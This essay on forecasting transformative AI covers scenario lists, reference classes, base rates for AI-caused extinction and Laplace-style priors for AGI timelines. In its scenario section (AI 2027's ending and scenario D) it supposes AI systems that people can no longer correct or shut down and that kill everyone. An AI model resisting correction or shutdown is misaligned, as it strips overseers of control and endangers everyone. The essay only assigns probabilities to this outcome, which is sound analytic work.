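No list is complete, so a careful forecaster adds a catch-all, an entry for "something not on this list". Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, gives the first nuclear test, in 1945, as one example of why this is needed. Before the test, the bomb's designers considered whether the fireball might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it would not, but they in effect kept a catch-all by acknowledging a "distinct possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple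 way.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an outcome that was not on the list of scenarios. The bomb's designers assumed that only one form of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. Lithium-7 also reacted, making the blast 2.5 times as powerful as they expected. Fallout exposed people in the Marshall Islands to high levels of radiation.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford called the general difficulty the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they have thought of. Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this is risky for theories about things nobody can observe directly. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. Ruling out every rival on a list supports the remaining theory only if the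 list included the true one.

A forecaster has an advantage over Stanford's scientists because some questions divide the future completely, such as whether world output will grow by more than 15 percent a year. A list built from such questions has a place for every outcome, including those nobody has imagined. But this does not settle how much probability the unimagined outcomes deserve. Evidence is also hard to apply to them, because nobody can say how likely an observation would be under a scenario nobody has described.

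### *AI 2027* and the most likely path

Some forecasters write a single scenario in great detail instead of a list. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional leading AI company whose systems take over AI research and far surpass human abilities by around the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which people slow down and keep control.

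A path can be more likely than any other single path and still probably not happen. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened (again, an invented figure). The whole story then has a probability of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A version of the story that differs only at the last step has a probability of 2.7 percent. The original is four times as likely, but there is still an 89 percent chance that events will depart from it at some step. If the first five steps come true, the chance of the full story rises only to 33 percent.

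The dates in such a story need similar care, because the most likely date for an event (the mode) can differ from the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened (the median). Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the probabilities don't add up to half until then. The mode often comes before the median in forecasts like this, because a breakthrough can arrive decades from now but cannot arrive before today.

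Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that *AI 2027* was a modal forecast and that its writers' modes were earlier than their medians. A reader who took 2027 as the writers' even-odds date would have misread the forecast.

Events have nevertheless stayed fairly close to the scenario. Todd reports, citing an update from the AI Futures Project itself, that progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. At that pace, an event the scenario predicted 30 months after publication would happen after 33 to 43 months. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

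This is good evidence about the speed of AI progress, and it counts against dismissing the scenario as too fast. It is much weaker evidence about the two endings, because the early steps would have looked similar in many futures that end differently.

### Five scenarios for one question

Suppose AI systems can do all cognitive work at least as well as people, for no more than it costs to employ a person. The list below divides up what could happen in the next twenty years. Its thresholds are arbitrary, but a forecaster needs some to know which scenario has come true.

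- A: World output grows by an average of at least 15 percent a year for five years or more, and people stay in control of AI.
- B: Growth, averaged over five years at a time, stays within the range seen since 1950, and people stay in control.
- C: Governments agree on strict international limits that hold AI well below its technical potential for at least half the period.
- D: People permanently lose the ability to correct or shut down the AI systems that run the world's important institutions, or those systems kill everyone.
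- E: Something else happens.

The scenarios have to exclude one another, so when a world fits several of them, D takes priority, followed by C. For example, a world where strict limits hold for twelve years and people then lose control counts as D. "People" in A and B can also mean a small group, so a dictatorship with obedient AI and very fast growth would count as A. Anyone who cares about the difference between a dictatorship and a democracy would need to split A in two.

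Montgomery and Nelson would probably object to several of these entries, because they advise scenario writers to aim for a "minimal rewrite of the future" and to avoid assuming major technological disruptions. Their advice works when there is a normal future to depart from. But a writer who followed it in 2020 would probably have ruled out a scenario in which AI systems solve hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, and Todd says this had happened by October 2026.

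The premise has no precedent, and each scenario adds something else that has never happened. In scenario A, the world economy grows by 15 percent in a year, which it has never come close to doing. Some countries have grown by about 10 percent a year for decades, but largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had.

Scenario B has the most familiar numbers, but it requires growth to stay ordinary even when a company can add workers by buying more computers. Growth did stay within a fairly narrow range as electricity and computers spread, but those technologies left a lot of work that only people could do. With AI, growth could stay ordinary if physical bottlenecks held the economy back, or if people refused to let AI do most jobs.

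Scenario C has partial precedents, since governments have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they have never jointly restricted a technology that nearly every industry wants to use. The precedents for scenario D are also partial, because although peoples have often lost control of their own affairs, they have always lost it to other people.

The catch-all, E, is partly an exception. It includes a world war or a long economic collapse, both of which have happened before, though never in a world with AI this capable. It also includes growth that is faster than any since 1950 but too slow to count as A, and outcomes that nobody has thought of. The fault-tree experiment suggests that forecasters will give E too little probability if it is labeled only "something else", so they should see these examples too. They should also describe the other four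 scenarios in about equal detail, because a vivid story about D could draw probability away from B just by being more detailed. Listing the parts of E separately would increase the number of scenarios from five to eight, which changes the result for anyone who starts by giving each one an equal share.

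## Using past cases that only partly fit

A base rate taken from partial precedents for the five scenarios, such as past bans on weapons, can depend heavily on which past cases the forecaster counts. One event usually resembles several groups of past cases, and those groups can have very different records.

### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to two groups, smokers and marathon runners, that die at different rates. The group of women who do both would fit her better, but it may be too small to give a reliable rate. This is the trade-off Venn described. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His rule gives no answer for the marathon-running smoker, because the statistics on smokers and on runners are both reliable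 and neither group contains the other.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Many philosophers have treated it as a flaw in frequentism. The classical account defines a probability as a share of equally possible outcomes, so someone has to decide how to divide the outcomes. The logical account defines it as how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so someone has to choose the evidence. The propensity account defines it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, which depends on what counts as part of the set-up. Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can escape the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek objects that they then cannot explain why anyone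 should act on a probability.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The runner has one probability of dying this year given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons, and the two do not contradict each other. He concedes that an insurer still has to choose which one to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) follows him here and takes the real question to be which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

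Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across many cases, although they cannot solve it for any single case. Someone forecasting what highly capable AI will do to humanity has only one case to predict.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a post to a futurist mailing list, argued that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. He wanted cases that were close to independent draws from one distribution, like repeated throws of the same die. He considered anything looser an analogy, and said people tend to pick their analogies after deciding what to conclude. Robin Hanson (2005), replying under the same title, said that useful comparisons don't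 need such a close match. He even suggested a reference class for events that supposedly have none, made up of past occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it.

By 2008 Hanson had a more specific class in mind, occasions when growth had jumped to a much faster rate with little warning. He counted perhaps four: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. AI might bring the next jump.

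In 2010 a member of the forum LessWrong who wrote as "taw" published a post on the reference class of the "unclassreferenceable". Taw classed belief in the Singularity, an expected burst of self-improvement that would take AI far beyond human abilities, among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and claimed that such beliefs had come true 0 percent of the time.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, answered both of them. He began with the kind of experiment that had earned the outside view its reputation. Japanese students expected to finish an essay 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said 1 day before, which would have been a better prediction than the one based on their plans. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view here because the new essay was as similar to the past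 essays as they were to each other, and the same habits presumably produced all of them. He compared it to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws.

The arrival of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI are not samples from the same population, so people can disagree about which past cases to compare AI with. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a class that suits it. He proposed his own class of two earlier changes in how complex things come about, the origin of life and the point at which human design joined evolution. Those cases suggest that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look far too conservative.

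Yudkowsky then imagined looking back from three different futures. If one AI system had rapidly improved itself, people would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy had sped up, they would compare that to farming, and if nothing had happened, they would compare the episode to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Each comparison would seem obvious in hindsight, which doesn't help a forecaster choose one beforehand. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions would be weak and vague.

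Yudkowsky also complained about manners. Hanson had written that people who argue for exceptions to the outside view often want to show off inside knowledge, and taw had dismissed the Singularity out of hand. Yudkowsky thought such remarks penalise anyone who keeps arguing, and that the essay experiments could not justify doing so on a subject so different from essays.

In the comments Hanson called this unfair, since he had spent years discussing the details. He described inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. Forecasters near the outside end use categories that are based on visible features and that many people have found useful, while those near the inside end use less familiar categories and longer chains of inference. He wanted both sides to look at the track record of their categories, including Yudkowsky's favourites, "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky agreed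 that Hanson did not usually try to close discussion, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post.

The same thread contains a short example of the game. Hanson thought the obvious outside view on meeting aliens was the record of past contacts between human societies. Yudkowsky asked why it was not instead a trend line in which contacts become more peaceful as technology improves, which would imply that advanced aliens would be very peaceful. He suspected that people look for a reference class that supports what they already believe, and that calling it the "outside view" then hides their reasons for choosing it.

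Yudkowsky's standard is stricter than the evidence requires. Elections and missile tests are much less alike than one student's essays, yet forecasters who used comparison classes in the IARPA tournament were somewhat more accurate. But those questions stayed open for months, while the world mostly stayed the same. Hanson's demand for a track record is fair, but it also applies to causal arguments about AI, which had hardly any track record in 2010.

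### What "outside view" covers

Some of the confusion comes from the term itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, collected the ways he had heard people use it. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists these among others:

- computing a frequency from a reference class
- extending a trend
- mixing the results of several methods by intuition
- correcting for a suspected bias, again by intuition
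- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrusting a claim because it sounds weird.

In 1993, Kahneman and Lovallo used "outside view" to mean comparing a case with a reference class of similar cases. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20 percent of current uses of the term involve a reference class, and he objects that the other uses give different methods the scientific reputation of this one. He listed the things people call the outside view and the things they call the inside view, and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive is on both lists.

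He recommends dropping both terms and naming the method instead. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which rests on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Hanson's four jumps are an analogy.

A later reviewer on the forum found the ban too absolute. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that tabooing a word is usually meant to make people think about what they mean by it, after which they can use it again. Another reader kept the terms to mark a real difference between looking for patterns and reasoning about mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own. Both sides want forecasters to say more exactly what they are doing, which for anyone who claims a base rate means naming and counting the cases.

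### Base rates for extinction by AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to count cases for AI. Freitas-Groff looked for classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI could belong to, and worked out how often each had ended in something like extinction. The table shows four of these classes, with his estimates over fifty years.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
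|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that it drives extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious or deadly defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance that asteroids, biological attacks and the like kill everyone | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

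The range for species is so wide because he has to decide which species count as newly capable. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the rate is 50 percent. But as far as he knows, the other seven great ape species have caused no extinctions, so the average across all eight is 6.25 percent. Across the roughly 450 primate species, the average is 0.11 percent. Counting genera (groups of related species) instead of species raises the human figure to 67 percent and the great ape figure to 17 percent.

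The estimate also depends on which victims we choose for comparison. On present trends, about 16 percent of mammal species will die out within a century, far below the share of megafauna that humans wiped out. When people introduced a predatory mammal to an island, the chance that a given bird species there would die out rose by about 0.6 percentage points, but introducing a plant-eating mammal had no such effect.

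He then has to use this record to estimate what fifty years of AI would do. If AI moved no faster than an evolving species, it would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. If its effects depended on how much computing it did, those years could count for more than all of human history. He gives the two assumptions equal weight. His average for species is 6.7 percent in the summary and 8.2 percent in the body of the document, but this difference matters little compared with the choices behind the figures.

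Using known threats as the reference class gives a much lower number. These include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks, for which other researchers had made estimates with some basis in data. Freitas-Groff thinks AI belongs with them because people argue that it too could kill everyone, and killing everyone is hard. He expects these rates to be too low for AI, since an asteroid does not pursue a goal. But he also sees a case that they are too high, because scientists have studied these threats carefully and the danger from AI is harder to demonstrate.

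For inventions, he counted past technologies that an observer might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so he estimated the risk with a formula for events that have never happened. The result depends on how finely he divides the technologies. Nine broad categories give a risk of 5 percent each, and about 80 separate inventions give 0.6 percent each. He also calculated how large the risk could be without making survival very surprising. With nine categories, a 40 percent risk from each would leave humanity about a 1 percent chance of surviving all nine.

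He acknowledges that product defects are a weak reference class. More than half of car models are recalled at some point, but the chance that tainted meat kills someone is tiny, and nobody knows which kind of defect corresponds to an AI-caused catastrophe. He also finds past AI incidents uninformative about extinction, because at most a few dozen had killed anyone and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data.

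To combine the classes, he starts with equal weights, reduces them where two measures largely overlap, and then adjusts for how relevant each class seems. Species get the most weight, then known threats, and the rest get far less. He concludes that different ways of doing this give priors on human extinction from AI by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

He does not derive the two endpoints, but his tables show how a forecaster could arrive near either without making an arithmetic error. Someone who relied only on the known threats would get about 1 in 19,000. Someone who treated AI as a new genus of great ape and people as the megafauna would get 17 percent, or about 1 in 6.

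The same exercise gives higher figures for how much of the world AI might control. Freitas-Groff measured, for example, how much land humans use and what share of assets governments and companies hold, and his priors range from 5 to 60 percent. A high figure need not mean that people lose control, because they might still decide what AI systems do with the resources, as he explains in comments on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*.

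One commenter there suggested that the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared were a closer match than mammoths. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that, of about 18 species in our genus, our own had perhaps driven one to extinction, with climate change a likelier cause for most of the others. That would be about 6 percent, close to his average for all species. He left the class out because the evidence was so unclear, but looking into it persuaded him to give more weight to species in general. He added that he means these priors as starting points, and that his final beliefs about the risks were higher than any of them.

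### Two kinds of average

Freitas-Groff reports two overall averages for the fifty-year risk of extinction, both calculated from the same reference classes. The arithmetic mean is about 3.8 percent and the geometric mean is about 0.03 percent, more than a hundred times lower.

A simplified version with two classes and equal weights shows how this happens. The arithmetic mean adds the rates and divides by two. For species and known threats, that gives

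(6.7% + 0.005%) / 2 ≈ 3.4%

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

√(6.7% × 0.005%) ≈ 0.2%

Freitas-Groff applies the second method to odds, which makes little difference for numbers this small. Suppose the danger from known threats is ten times smaller. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.06 percent. A single rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with the next-lowest estimate.

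Which average is right depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. Suppose she thinks AI is equally likely to behave like a newly capable species or like the known threats, and she accepts the rate for each. The rules of probability then require the arithmetic mean, because there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is 6.7 percent. The geometric mean makes more sense if the classes are rough measurements of one underlying risk, each of which may be too high or too low by some multiple. People often use the geometric mean to combine expert forecasts for a similar reason.

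The arithmetic mean looks easier to defend here, because two rates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand are unlikely to be measurements of the same thing, and the arguments for each class rest on different ideas of what AI is. But the result comes almost entirely from the highest rates. In the two-class example, it is half of 6.7 percent, and it would fall to 0.7 percent if a forecaster gave species a weight of one tenth.

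### Growth over 150 years and over 10,000

The length of the record can matter as much as the choice of reference class. Over the last 150 years, the richest economies have grown by a fairly steady few percent a year, and the expectation that this would continue has held up better than many detailed arguments that it would stop. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's coal would become too costly to sustain the country's growth, but the economy kept growing.

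David Roodman's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy instead uses roughly the last 10,000 years, whose long acceleration led Karnofsky to expect explosive growth. Hanson goes back further. The first four columns below give his figures as Yudkowsky quotes them, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Period | Began | What grew | Doubling time | Doublings in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
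| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years | 16 |
| Hunters | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years | 9 |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | Population | 860 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 1730 | The economy | 58 years, later 15 | 5 to 20 so far |

The doubling time in each new period was 57 to 267 times shorter than in the last, if we use the later growth rate for industry. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's extrapolation was one to two weeks. An economy growing at 15 percent a year takes five years to double, so any of these rates would far exceed the threshold for scenario A. Yudkowsky found the argument interesting but did not accept it, because the periods were too different. The table supports his objection, since the quantity that doubles changes from brain size to population to economic output.

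Even if we accept the long record, the estimate depends on how we count it. Two jumps in about 10,000 years give a 0.4 percent chance of one in any twenty-year period. But the earlier periods lasted about 16, 9 and 7 doublings, and the industrial period may already have had that many, so by this measure a jump could come at any time. Ord's prior on a decisive century also depended on whether he counted centuries or lives.

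To choose between the two records, a forecaster needs some idea of why growth sped up and then levelled off. One common explanation is that more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. This loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can do research, higher output could buy more computers and therefore more researchers, and the loop would start again. A forecaster who believes this has a reason to use the long record, while one who expects energy or physical experiments to hold research back has a reason to stay with the last 150 years. Both would be appealing to history, but they disagree about causes, as Yudkowsky complained in 2010.

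### Choosing classes in practice

Forecasters can at least avoid the worst reference classes, such as those with the answer built into their definition. Steinhardt's *Base Rates and Reference Classes* cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3 percent chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Its reference class was candidates who are good with the media but who, "let's be real, could never be president". No such candidate had ever won, so the article started from a base rate of zero and raised its estimate to 3 percent because of Trump's strong polling.

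Steinhardt recommends using the simplest reference class and adjusting only for factors that are objective and obviously important, such as a president's age. Anyone could look up how often candidates with similar poll numbers have won, and two people would get about the same result. Taw's class of beliefs in a coming new world doesn't allow such consistent counting. When a prediction of sweeping change comes true, people remember it as good judgement rather than as a belief in a new world, so the successes tend to drop out of the count. Hanson's class is better in this respect. It consists of events that someone called unlike anything else, and a researcher could decide what belongs in it without knowing how each case turned out.

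A simple class can still be irrelevant. "Consumer products" is easy to define but gives little information about extinction. Steinhardt's alternative is to average over many ways of drawing the class, so that no single choice dominates. This works well when the classes give similar estimates, as they did for Biden's chances of completing his term. When the estimates differ as much as Freitas-Groff's do, the weights and the type of average largely determine the result, and some critics conclude that no class is good enough to guide policy. Averaging can also give similar classes too much influence. Megafauna species and megafauna genera are two measurements of one event, so giving both full weight would count that event twice.

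Beck's question, whether the conditions behind the past cases still hold, is useful even within a single class. Humans arrived suddenly in the Americas and Australia, where 62 to 80 percent of megafauna died out. The figure was 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer. A forecaster who expects AI to improve over decades, in full view of the people it might threaten, has a reason to prefer the lower range, while one who expects a sudden jump has a reason to prefer the higher. Either choice depends on a theory of how AI will develop, which can't be tested against the extinction record.

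Freitas-Groff's best defence of the exercise is that it shows which class a person must rely on to reach a given number. Among his classes, only the effect of humans on megafauna gives a chance of extinction well above 50 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 70 percent has to explain why that one case deserves nearly all the weight, or offer an argument that doesn't depend on past cases. Someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 has to explain why a system that can make plans would be about as dangerous as an asteroid.

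## Setting a prior for something that has never happened

Freitas-Groff could count past cases, though he had to decide which of them AI resembles. A forecaster who trusts none of the reference classes needs another way to choose a prior. The oldest is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. It works for a die because the six faces are the obvious things to treat alike. Applied to the five scenarios for highly capable AI, it gives each of them 20 percent. But if the forecaster lists the parts of the catch-all separately, there are eight scenarios, and the probability that people lose control of AI falls to 12.5 percent without any new evidence about AI.

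### Equal shares of what?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that indifference can give conflicting answers even when the possibilities are clearly defined. Suppose a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less. If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the faces have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, it is 1/8. Knowing how the factory's machines work might give us a reason to prefer one of these answers, but indifference alone does not.

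Forecasts about technology have the same problem. Suppose someone knows only that AGI will take between 1 and 10,000 years of research. Spreading the probability evenly over the years gives about a 1 percent chance that 100 years will be enough. Spreading it evenly over powers of ten (1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, and so on) gives 50 percent.

People's intuitive judgements also depend on how the options are divided up. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that the probabilities people give are biased towards equal shares for the listed events. They suggest that people typically start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know.

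The wording of a question can change how people divide probability among the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" leads people to consider two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" leads them to consider seven. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich put questions like these to two groups. With the second kind of wording, 49 percent of people answered with exactly the equal share, such as 1/7, compared with 19 percent with the first kind. The effect persisted when people had some relevant information. Those who had read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter gave a median chance of success of 40 percent under one wording and 23 percent under the other.

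Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans. Partition priming mostly appeared again, but it was weaker. They found no consistent sign of it in one of the judgement questions or when people chose whether to take a bet. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same bias in lower and upper probabilities, so letting people give a range doesn't solve the problem.

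*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief about the whole list. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 5 percent chance of scenario D, in which people lose control of AI, but a quarter of her judgement comes from a prior that gives each option an equal share. She would say 16 percent if someone asked only whether D will happen, 9 percent if D were one of five scenarios and 7 percent if it were one of eight. Asking her the question in more than one form would at least reveal that her answer depends on the number of options.

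### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to the chance of an event instead of to the outcomes. He assumed that an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each trial, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial. Each trial then gives information about the chance.

The resulting formula needs no calculus. Draw a line from 0 to 1 and place a mark on it at random to represent the unknown chance. For each trial, place another mark at random, and count the trial as a success if its mark falls to the left of the first one. After *n* trials there are *n* + 1 marks on the line, with *n* + 2 gaps between and around them. We don't know how wide the gaps are, and since all the marks fell at random, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. If *s* trials have succeeded, *s* marks lie to the left of the original mark,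 so *s* + 1 of the gaps do too. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

When *s* is zero, this is the 1/(*n* + 2) rule that Steinhardt applied to lateness and Ord adapted for decisive events. Laplace's own example was someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. After three sunrises, this person should give a fourth a 4/5 chance, whereas the simple frequency would give it 100%. The formula is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and then taking the frequency.

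The Jeffreys prior, named after the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a success and half a failure instead:

(*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on chances close to 0 or 1, since many things nearly always happen or hardly ever do. It also avoids a version of the cube problem, because a forecaster gets the same prior whether she describes the unknown quantity as a chance, as odds or on some other scale. But it still depends on what she counts as a trial.

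We can apply both rules to AGI. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year from 1956 to 2025 as a failed trial gives 70 failures. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1/72 chance of arriving in 2026, or about 1.4 percent. The chance that it stays away for ten years is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

so the chance that it arrives by the end of 2035 is 1 − 71/81, or about 12 percent. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.7 percent for the first year and 6.4 percent for the ten years. The two priors sound almost equally neutral, yet the choice between them halves the forecast.

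### Why the rule fails for AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, works out what the scientists at Dartmouth would have forecast using Laplace's rule. Before any trial, *n* and *s* are both zero, so the formula gives a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year. The chance within ten years is 91 percent. The Jeffreys prior also gives 50 percent for the first year, but 82 percent for ten years.

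Nobody who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have accepted those numbers. The error also affects later forecasts. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet, but even before anyone started working on it, there was good reason to expect a long wait.

Another problem is that the estimate depends on the chosen length of a trial. If each trial lasts two years, Laplace's rule gives an 83 percent chance of AGI in the first decade, and if each lasts a month, it gives 99 percent. This problem mostly disappears as failures accumulate. After 70 years of failure, monthly trials give 12.5 percent for the next ten years and yearly trials give 12.3 percent.

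Davidson keeps the idea of imaginary trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the first-trial probability *p*, which is the chance of success at the first attempt
- the number of virtual successes *v*, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to *p* as failures accumulate
- the start date, before which failures reveal little about the chance of success afterwards
- the definition of a trial, such as a year of research.

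He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some general knowledge but nothing about how AI systems work. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and then heard only how much time, labour and computing power researchers were using and whether they had built AGI. His definition of AGI also requires the programs to cost no more than a person doing the same work.

The formula follows from counting the imaginary trials. The first-trial probability is the share of them that are successes, so there must be *v*/*p* imaginary trials altogether. After *n* real failures the share is *v* / (*v*/*p* + *n*), which is the same as

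1 / (1/*p* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule has *p* = 1/2 and *v* = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has both equal to 1/2. Davidson prefers *p* = 1/300 and *v* = 1. After 70 failures, these values give a 1/370 chance of success in the next year and a 1 − 369/379 chance, or about 2.6 percent, within the next ten years.

The table applies several priors to the same 70 failures. Its second column gives the forecast that each would have produced in 1956.

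| Prior | Chance of AGI within 100 years, judged in 1956 | Chance in 2026 | Chance in 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (*p* = 1/2, *v* = 1) | 99% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Jeffreys (*p* = 1/2, *v* = 1/2) | 94% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| *p* = 1/100, *v* = 1 | 50% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| *p* = 1/300, *v* = 1 | 25% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| *p* = 1/1000, *v* = 1 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The ten-year forecasts differ by a factor of about 13, although every row uses the same evidence. In the last three rows, the forecast depends mainly on *p*. Seventy failures only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected to wait about 300 years would hardly be surprised by 70 years without the event.

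In this framework, decades of failed attempts to build AGI are not enough to push the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 much below 5 percent. This undermines the common sceptical argument that AGI must still be far off because of those failures. Anyone who gives a lower probability must have started out expecting AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years, and should be able to explain why.

### Where 1 in 300 comes from

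Davidson chooses *p* by comparing AGI with four classes of past or planned achievements. He gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, and lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from the list, he suggests a 25 percent chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to *p* = 1/300. A more optimistic reading of 50 percent within 50 years gives *p* = 1/50.

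Two of the other classes set upper limits on *p*. If people have lived through about two technological changes as large as AGI would be, *p* should be below about 1/130. The second limit comes from the transformative technologies that scientists are now trying to build. Giving each of them a high chance of success would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade, so Davidson sets this limit at about 1/100, with little confidence in the exact figure.

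The best data come from mathematics, where an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson considers this the least relevant reference class, since building AGI is not much like proving a theorem. The rate also predates the recent AI successes in mathematics that Todd describes.

He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide from a research organisation that studies AI trends, also stresses that the choice of classes makes a very big difference. The guide misstates Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is actually his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a year. A first-trial probability that high would have implied about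 an 80 percent chance of AGI within a century of the Dartmouth workshop.

A forecaster who can't settle on one value of *p* can spread her belief over several. Suppose she starts with equal weight on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The first value made success before 2020 very likely, so the 64 failures count heavily against it, and the weights become about 7, 36 and 56 percent. If she kept the weights equal, she would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 9.5 percent instead of 5.4 percent.

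### The other three inputs

The number of virtual successes matters less than *p*. Davidson chose this number by asking how much a run of failures should change someone's mind. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With 10 virtual successes, the estimate falls only to 1/110. With 0.1 virtual successes, it falls to 1/1100. Davidson finds the first change too small and the second too large, and prefers a value between 0.5 and 1, which gives an estimate between 1/300 and 1/200.

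The start date also matters less when years are weighted by how much technological progress they contained. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since the first cities, and so count every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial. That cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4 percent to 0.2 percent. However, a year in the Bronze Age contained far less progress than a year today. When Davidson weights each year by a rough measure of progress, the period before 1956 amounts to only 139 trials, and the estimate rises back to about 3 percent.

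Changing the definition of a trial makes a larger difference. The amount of research needed for AGI could be uncertain by several powers of ten, so Davidson prefers to count each 1 percent increase in the total research done so far as one trial. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical 4.3 percent a year gets the same forecast as before. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year. Each calendar year therefore counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 years before 2020 become about 159 failures, and the next 16 years contain about 40 more attempts:

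1 − (299 + 159) / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

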